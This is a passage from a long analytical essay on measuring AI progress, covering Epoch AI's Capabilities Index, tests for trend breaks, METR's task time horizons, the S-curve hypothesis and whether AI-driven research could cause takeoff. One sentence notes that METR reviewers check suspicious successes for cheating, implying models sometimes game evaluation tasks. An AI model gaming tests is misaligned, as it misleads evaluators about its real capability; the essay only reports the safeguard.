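Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in February 2026 with *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, which argues that the cost per task can rise for two different reasons. Suppose a person earns $60 an hour and an AI model spends $2 on a task that takes the person one hour. If a newer model spends $16 on a task that takes the person eight hours, the cost per task has grown eightfold, but the AI still costs about 3% as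 much as the person. If the newer model instead spends $16 on the original one-hour task, its cost has risen to 27% of the person's. Progress brings the cost of AI closer to the cost of human work only in the second case.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 had come from models taking on larger tasks at a steady fraction of human cost. He illustrated the argument with invented data and allowed for exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used an unusually large amount of computation.

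METR's records support him, at least for software. When models succeed at tasks near their 50% time horizon, they typically cost around 3% as much as a person, and this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. Ord had found signs of the opposite in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, where he divided the budget a model needed to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon. But a few long, expensive tasks largely determine that budget, so his method exaggerates the hourly cost of ordinary ones. The 3% figure understates costs because it leaves out failed attempts.

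Greenblatt's defence does not apply to o3's highest ARC-AGI score. The puzzles were the same size as before, and OpenAI spent about 900 times what a person would have cost. That part of the result came from spending more, and OpenAI could not have repeated the gain by spending another 172 times as much, because the score was already close to the maximum. The training method stayed in use, and other companies soon adopted it. Separate statistical evidence suggests that progress sped up after 2024, and the method may have contributed. But there was no sign that AI had done much of the work of inventing the method, so even a lasting acceleration would not have amounted to takeoff.

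### GPT-5 and the opposite mistake

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman compared it to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users were disappointed. They missed GPT-4o's friendlier tone, and on the first day a fault in the software that chose between versions of GPT-5 made the model seem less capable than it was. Within ten days, Cal Newport had asked in the *New Yorker*, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the *Financial Times* was again asking whether AI was hitting a wall.

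METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. That increase is roughly what a doubling every seven months would predict. The uncertainty range was wide, from about one hour to four and a half, so the result could not rule out a faster trend. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored 9.9% at 73 cents a puzzle, while o3 at its medium setting had scored 2.9% at $2.52.

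GPT-5 disappointed people partly because its name led them to expect a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It was that large a step compared with GPT-4, whose time horizon was about five minutes. But OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in o1 and o3, so regular users saw only the last part of it in GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 25% in Epoch AI's own test on FrontierMath, the same score that had caused so much excitement when OpenAI announced it for o3.

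## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the change of trend in 2024

The version of o3 that OpenAI released scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's straight-line trend through the record scores of reasoning models is at 145.7 on o3's release date and 150.1 on GPT-5's. So o3, which caused a sensation, was about one point above the trend, and GPT-5, which caused disappointment, was almost exactly on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, estimates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although this estimate is based on few scores for the oldest models.

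An index that covers several years can also show whether the rate of progress has changed. All of Epoch AI's analyses show that this rate roughly doubled in 2024. They show no clear sign of a further increase, at least until the autumn of 2026, when new models scored well above the trend line.

### How the index is built

In the formula behind the index, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability C and on the benchmark's difficulty D and steepness α. A model whose ability equals D is expected to score 50%. The steepness, which educational testers call discrimination, is high if the tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. It is low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

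One model that has taken two tests can link models that have only taken one. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini has an ability of 142 at its medium setting, and it scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. Turned around, the formula becomes

α(C − D) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

The right-hand side is 1.27 for a score of 78% and −1.45 for 19%. If we assume for simplicity that α is 0.2 for both tests, the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME is 1.27 ÷ 0.2 = 6.3 points below the model's ability, at about 136. The difficulty of FrontierMath is 7.3 points above the model's ability, at about 149. An older model that scored 27% on OTIS Mock AIME would then have an ability of 131, 5 points below that test's difficulty, and a newer model that scored 73% on FrontierMath would have an ability of 154, 5 points above that test's difficulty. These two models have no test in common, but GPT-5 mini's scores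 on both tests put them on the same scale.

In practice, nobody knows any of these values beforehand, so a computer searches for the combination that best reproduces the known scores. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 values from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per value. The scores came from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for about four-fifths of the variation between models. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

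The calculation does not use release dates, so the method does not force the scores to rise along a straight line. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, paid for the paper and employed two of its five authors, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

### Testing for a trend break

The simplest test for a trend break compares how well one straight line and two lines that meet at a bend fit the record scores. Epoch AI ran this test on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

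A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, even if the rate never changed, because it has more numbers to adjust. Statisticians therefore use criteria that add a penalty for each extra number. On the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, the straight line scored 48.8 and the bent line 43.6, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the bend. The Bayesian criterion, which penalised the extra numbers more heavily, gave odds of less than 6 to 1.

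Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from its data and repeated the test on each. The bent line did better in about 90% of the samples on the first criterion and 80% on the second. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1, so the data support an acceleration much more strongly than any particular size for it.

The estimated bend comes before OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The method could explain the early date. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, a test that forces the two lines to meet will place the bend too early. In Epoch AI's later figures, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models in September 2024 and rises 7.8 points a year faster. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it meets the other line 0.6 years earlier (4.7 ÷ 7.8), in February 2024.

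But progress may also have sped up before reasoning models arrived. Among models without reasoning, the best score rose by 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in May 2024, then by 8.8 points in the nine and a half months to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. Still, it suggests that the term "reasoning models" partly refers to several changes that happened at about the same time, including, according to Epoch AI, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

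### Four measures and eight curves

Comparing one line with two ignores the possibility that progress speeds up smoothly, and it judges each line by the same data used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) addressed both weaknesses. It fitted eight candidate curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

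| Curve | Formula, with t for time | What it implies about the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Separate lines | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and other models | May jump once and then be constant at a new level |
| Bent line | One or two straight segments, whichever the data justify | Changes once at most |
| Logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
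| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

The hyperbola is the "singularity" in its literal mathematical sense. The time horizon is already on a logarithmic scale, so even the single line means exponential growth in hours.

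Epoch AI compared the curves by cross-validation, which tests a curve on data that was not used to fit it. For the ECI, the analysts fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict scores over the following six months, a period they had chosen in advance. They recorded the error, added the next model to the data and repeated the process until no models were left. A curve that is too flexible does badly in this test because it fits chance variation in the earlier scores and so predicts later scores poorly.

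How often companies release models could also distort the result, since a burst of releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. One used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another used the best score available on each day. All four led to the same broad conclusions. Epoch AI also removed observations to see whether a different curve would then fit best.

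Progress sped up on three of the four measures, compared with a single straight-line trend from 2023 onwards. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

The "three out of four" result is weaker confirmation than it sounds. The ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and an older mathematics test, so they would tend to speed up together. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. By April 2026 everyone knew that reasoning models had been important, but a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to show anything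 but a large change.

### Why no growth law stands out

On each measure, several curves that bend upwards predicted about as well as the winner, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise law of growth. Suppose, for example, that one index rises by 6 points a year for 18 months and then by 14 points a year for another 18. A second index follows a quadratic curve, and its rate climbs steadily from 4 to 16 points a year over the same period. Both gain 30 points in three years, and they are never more than 1.5 points apart. A typical frontier score on the ECI is uncertain by two or three points in either direction, so it would be hard to tell the two patterns apart with three years of real data.

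The two indices then separate, with the quadratic one 4 points ahead after one year and 12 points ahead after two. The first index accelerated once, while the quadratic one is still accelerating, as takeoff would require. The April test is good evidence that progress had sped up, but it could not show which of these two paths AI was on.

### The line since September 2024

Five months later, a straight line still fit Epoch AI's expanded data well. From September 2024, the record among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for other models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. All 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, lie within about two points of the line. If progress had been accelerating strongly throughout those 21 months, the latest models should be well above the line. The last three are above it, but by less than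 two points.

Over shorter periods, the measured trend depends heavily on the dates chosen. The frontier rose at 18 points a year from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5, but at 15 if the period starts two months earlier, with GPT-5. In mid-August 2026 an observer could have reported a slowdown, because no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 for two months and the record had fallen two points below the trend line.

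The record then rose in two large steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took it in September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model 166 points, almost exactly what the trend line implied for that month, but by November its score was 169. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a score of 174. That is six points above the trend line extended to that day, which stands at 168, or about five months ahead of schedule.

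Epoch AI had also calculated a range that had a 90% chance of containing the next record-setting score if the trend held. For 9 November, that range was about 164 to 174, which put Claude Fable 5.2 at its upper edge. A steady trend would produce a score that high about one time in twenty. But there had been two or three new records since June, and the chance of at least one landing that far above the trend was 10% to 15%, which is unusual enough to take seriously but far from conclusive.

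The choice of starting point again has a large effect. The frontier rose by 11.5 points in the five months between Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, or 27 points a year. This is just under 28 points a year, the doubled pace that corresponds to Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. However, a new line fitted to the 13 earlier records with the scores of 169 and 174 added has a slope of about 16 points a year, up only slightly from 14.

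The scores may still change because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in. GPT-6 Astra's three extra points equal more than two months of progress on the trend. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November, which shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI's contributions to AI research are speeding up progress, but add that the result is "just one data point". Later scores can narrow down the explanations, though they can't show whether AI caused the change. If Claude Fable 5.2 was a lucky exception, the record in May 2027 should be near the old line, at about 175. It should be about 181 if the model was a one-off jump followed by progress at the old rate, and about 188 if the pace has doubled.

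### How soon a doubled pace would show

Ho and colleagues used a simulation to test how quickly an index of this kind would reveal an acceleration. They generated hundreds of imaginary models whose abilities rose steadily until the start of 2027 and twice as fast after that. They gave each model a score on a random quarter of 30 imaginary benchmarks, with some random error in the models' abilities. Then they calculated the index from the scores alone, fitted a bent line to the record-setting models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor.

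With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and an eightfold increase in it made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

The method also raised many false alarms. In Ho and colleagues' simulations without any acceleration, it raised one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the pace has really doubled in 20 out of 100 cases, and the method detects all 20. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 cases, so only 40% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence.

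Detection within two or three months also depends on a steady supply of models. Reasoning models have set a new record on the real index about every seven and a half weeks, so an alarm that early would rest on one or two of them. When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores up to late 2025, it found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. That is just under their threshold of two, so the method, which often raises false alarms, would have missed the best-documented acceleration so far.

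### The problem of units

Index points have no natural unit, so an acceleration might come from how the scale is constructed. The choice of zero and the size of a point can't produce one, because neither affects the ratio between two slopes. Epoch AI therefore treats a slope of 14 as meaningless by itself but a change from 6 to 14 as informative.

Stretching one part of the scale more than another matters more, because it can make the faster trend disappear. If each point above 137, about where the line for reasoning models begins, were worth only 0.43 of a point below it, reasoning models would have advanced at 6 points a year, the same rate as their predecessors. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That follows from the formula's use of log odds, but the formula is a choice. Ho and colleagues also tried one in which scores rise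 in a straight line between 0% and 100%, and it predicted missing scores about equally well.

o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no model without reasoning scored higher until GPT-4.5, more than five months later. Stretching the scale would not change the order of the scores or the dates, so the jump that came with reasoning models was real. The steeper slope afterwards is harder to confirm this way, because only reasoning models have reached the higher part of the scale.

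The best support for the slope is METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours. Its doubling time also shortened in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that this made progress 40% faster. Two scales with such different units are unlikely to have been distorted at the same time. However, they agree only when the time horizon is counted in doublings rather than hours. When the ECI was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling, so a steady 14 points a year meant that the horizon grew about sevenfold annually. Since so much depends on the choice of scale, we can conclude little from small changes in slope, such as the one from 14 to 16 points a year.

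### Mathematics, code and other work

All three measures that sped up in the April test lean towards mathematics and programming. AI companies have worked hard on both fields, where tasks are largely verifiable and so suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. WeirdML may show that the acceleration is limited even within programming, since it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

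Ho and colleagues looked for a related distortion, in which companies tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading companies had published results with ten on which they had not. Models did better on the advertised ones, but the difference was equal to less than three months of progress and could be due to chance. This is some evidence that the index measures more than preparation for well-known tests. The comparison does not address the objection about verifiable tasks, because an unadvertised benchmark can also consist of tasks whose answers a computer can check.

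A single number also can't show how a model's abilities differ by subject. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat it with 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores is as large as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the trend line. If the index contained more mathematics and less programming, a different model might have held the record, on a different date.

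High scores do not guarantee good work outside the tests either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. This result shows the models' level of ability, but without similar tests of earlier models it does not show how fast AI is improving at such work. It does mean that a model five months ahead of the trend on the index is not necessarily five months closer to replacing a researcher.

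### The S-curve hypothesis

New technologies often improve quickly and then slow down as they approach a limit, which gives an S-shaped curve whose first half looks much like exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that this shape fits METR's time horizons at least as well as METR's own exponential. They were challenging the trend in time horizons rather than the ECI, but a plateau in one should show up in the other if the two continue to move together.

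Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to 15 frontier models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours is fastest, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, equivalent to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. An error of five minutes is small for a model with a horizon of nearly three hours, but it is as large as GPT-4's entire horizon. Measuring errors in minutes therefore favours a curve that follows the newest models closely. METR instead fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives old and new models equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

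An S-curve of this type reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The best time horizon in June 2025 was about an hour and a half, so the single curve implies a ceiling of little more than three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and was not in the data, already had an estimated horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The uncertainty range for that estimate started below two hours, so the estimate alone could not refute the curve.

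Their more elaborate model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Growth in the first is projected to peak in November 2024 and growth in the second on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. By June 2026 each S-curve would have covered at least half of its range. Each could then at most double, so the time horizon could grow less than fourfold after that date.

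ECI scores provide a rough check. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling, a fourfold increase is 10 points. The frontier rose by 11.5 points between 9 June and 9 November, so by this measure it has already exceeded the model's limit on all future progress. The conversion from points to doublings dates from 2025 and may have changed. Even so, a plateau should have slowed the index's rise, and the projected slowdown has not happened, since the September and November records were both above the earlier trend.

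The projection failed, but the reasoning behind it still holds. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, each taking off as the one before it flattens, keeps growing until the last one levels off. On this view, the acceleration of 2024 came from one new technology, reasoning, and continued growth depends on finding others. This fits the jump and the steeper straight line that Epoch AI found, and it doesn't require AI to speed up AI research. It also means that two years of straight-line growth are little evidence against a coming slowdown, since the line would look the same until the supply of new methods ran out.

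## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

METR's chart of time horizons became the best-known picture of AI progress largely because it measures progress in units of time, which people understand more easily than points on an index. In 2019, the best language model succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person two seconds. By autumn 2026, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Growth in time horizons sped up in 2024. It is less certain whether it has sped up again since, because the newest models can do most of the tasks on which METR has timed people.

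### How METR estimates a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a collection of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, and a program scores the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four professionals usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate.

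According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR then fits a curve for each model:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a person needs, in minutes. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the left-hand side is 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon of 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

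Suppose that a model has an α of 3.6 and a β of 0.6. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 23% |
| 17 hours | 8% |

This model's 50% horizon is 64 minutes and its 80% horizon is 13 minutes. If its successor has an α of 4.2, the 50% horizon doubles to 128 minutes. But the chance of success on 64-minute tasks rises only from 50% to 65%, so a doubled horizon can be a smaller improvement than it sounds.

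A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Six attempts at one task therefore reveal much less about a model than single attempts at six different tasks.

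The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day. The horizons also apply only to the kind of task METR tested. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

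### The record since 2019

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Among the models they tested, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

The data already showed signs of a faster trend from 2024, but only six models supported it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (August 2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to then. He had thought horizons of eight hours were possible by that point, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

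In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. On the new set, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every four months among models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months among the latest ones alone. The trend became steeper partly because METR measured old models again. Its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four, which made the rise to later models steeper. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Those it left out included GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have required significant changes to the supporting software. Most of the changes in the estimates were within the earlier margins of error.

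METR extended the tasks again in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Date of estimate | Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
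|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original collection | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent public models, including GPT-6 Astra | Extended with much longer and more open-ended tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Whether progress has doubled in speed depends on which trend is the baseline. With task length doubling every 3.6 months, progress is 1.9 times as fast as the seven-month trend but only 1.1 times as fast as the four-month trend. The four-month trend is arguably the right baseline for Anthropic's threshold, since much of it came before AI contributed much to AI research.

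### The limits of the task collection

Each increase in the time horizon brings it closer to the length of the longest tasks in the collection. METR acknowledged in a February 2026 progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. That month, it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. In early March, it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

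The 95% confidence interval for the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 can complete runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings, which is over 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because there were few very long tasks, many of their human completion times were guesses, and the best models had almost saturated the task collection.

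The invented curve shows why a saturated collection of tasks gives such imprecise estimates. Suppose one model has a horizon of 16 hours and another has 32, with β still at 0.6. They succeed almost equally often on one-hour tasks, at 92% and 95%. The difference is clearest on the longest tasks. Out of ten 16-hour tasks, the first model would solve about five and the second six or seven, so one flawed task or lucky success could hide the doubling in horizon.

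Claude Opus 4.6 also had an unusually large gap between its estimated 50% and 80% horizons. In February, its 50% horizon was about 14 times its 80% horizon of 1 hour and 3 minutes, compared with 5.5 times for GPT-5. This might mean that newer models attempt longer tasks without becoming equally reliable, but some of the apparent loss of reliability is probably noise. METR's curves predicted unseen results better when all models had the same β, which forces the ratio between the two horizons to be constant.

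In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published no further time horizons using that collection of tasks.

### Longer tasks with estimated times

The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, including more open-ended ones, which lets METR distinguish between the best models again. Few people will spend weeks on a test task, so most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, and any bias in them now affects the trend.

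If METR overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, all horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time changes if the errors are larger for long tasks. o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half in April 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September 2026. That is 4.7 doublings in 17 months, or one every 3.6 months. If the tasks rated at 40 hours really take 20, there were only 3.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. A twofold error in the length of long tasks could therefore hide a substantial acceleration or make one appear where there was none.

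METR's average time for a task also leaves out people who failed, so it may understate how hard the task is. In a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the measured times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

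That is good evidence for the change from seven months to four, which is far too large to come from these choices. It is weaker evidence for the change from four months to 3.6, which is only 10%. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and true horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart indicates.

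### Equal ratios and unequal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined whether the two rises are equally hard for AI. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it. They related difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve (a spline) instead of a straight line.

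The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI was close to a straight line for most lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Suppose a model succeeds at 50% of three-minute tasks and 40% of half-hour tasks. If its success rate on the half-hour tasks rises to 50%, its horizon increases tenfold, although it has become only slightly better at either kind of task. The new curves predicted unseen results better than METR's method did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

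The flat stretch complicates claims of acceleration because frontier models crossed it just as the trend steepened. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes eleven months later. One might conclude that the acceleration was an illusion, since doublings were easier in that stretch.

But Nguyen and Fithian's other results count against this. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR had assumed a straight line across the whole range, which smoothed over the flat stretch and made its horizons behave like a measure of ability. A bend in METR's chart should therefore also appear in the ability estimates. The 2024 acceleration still holds, but not every doubling in task length represents the same amount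 of progress.

The same problem could return with tasks longer than 30 hours, since nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with length. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, an ordinary improvement could move the horizon from a week to a month, and the chart would appear to show a takeoff. If they are much harder, rapid improvement could look like a plateau. METR can check for either pattern only after it has enough long tasks and models that solve some of them.

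Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that every measure of AI ability has the same problem of units as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and so can usually rank models correctly but cannot establish how far apart they are. Taken strictly, this argument would rule out any measurement of acceleration in general ability. It would still allow the narrower claim that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling faster.

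### Why the trend steepened, and whether it should curve upwards

AI is unlikely to have caused much of the acceleration in 2024 by doing AI research, because the best models had horizons of a few minutes at the start of that year. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks is a more likely cause, since it improves the skills that METR's tasks measure.

If so, there is a good argument that the faster pace is temporary. Suppose that reinforcement learning begins as 1% of a company's training computation. Multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%, and multiplying it by ten again brings the total to about twice the original. A third tenfold increase brings it to 11 times the original. Each increase requires much more additional computation than the last, so progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no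 slowdown yet, though companies may still have been making the smaller, early increases during much of the period it covers.

Others expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, even if research does not speed up. A model fails at a long task when it makes a mistake and does not correct it. Suppose that mistakes come at a steady rate and that the horizon is inversely proportional to the share the model fails to correct. The horizon grows by a third if that share falls from 20% to 15%, by half if it then falls to 10%, and doubles if it falls again to 5%. If the share reached zero, the horizon would be infinite. Steady improvement in correcting mistakes would therefore produce a curve that bends upwards on a logarithmic chart. People seem to work like this, since someone who can manage a six-month project can often manage a year-long one.

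Such growth would not be takeoff, because it does not require AI to improve AI. Cotra argued in November that if the speedup AI gives to AI research compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She based her argument on evidence from inside Anthropic, not on the shape of METR's chart.

The measured horizons are the best argument against both kinds of upward curve. A hyperbola fitted the data up to March 2025 poorly, and later models fell short of the steepest projections. In a LessWrong discussion, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one participant noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, and Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, reached about an hour. These results count against the *AI 2027* curve, but a gentler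 accelerating curve could still fit.

Since then, the doubling time has stayed near four months, as it would after a single lasting acceleration. But Jonas Moss concluded in a February 2026 analysis, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, that METR's data could not distinguish between the competing trajectories. The extended collection will help distinguish them only if its estimated times are accurate enough to show whether successive doublings take, for example, 3.6 months and then 3.2.

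### Tests of judgement

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would leave out much of what researchers do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic. METR found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks, such as those where success is hard to measure or a mistake cannot be undone. In later work, models scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Such tests can check whether code runs correctly, but they often miss problems that would stop a colleague from using the code.

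This matters for takeoff because AI research includes choosing which questions to pursue and judging whether results are meaningful. METR therefore added tests of judgement to the November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

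Models improved somewhat at designing evaluations. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But these grades have no unit, so they cannot show whether judgement is improving as quickly as programming, let alone whether its improvement is speeding up. A design can also meet a minimum standard and still not be worth using.

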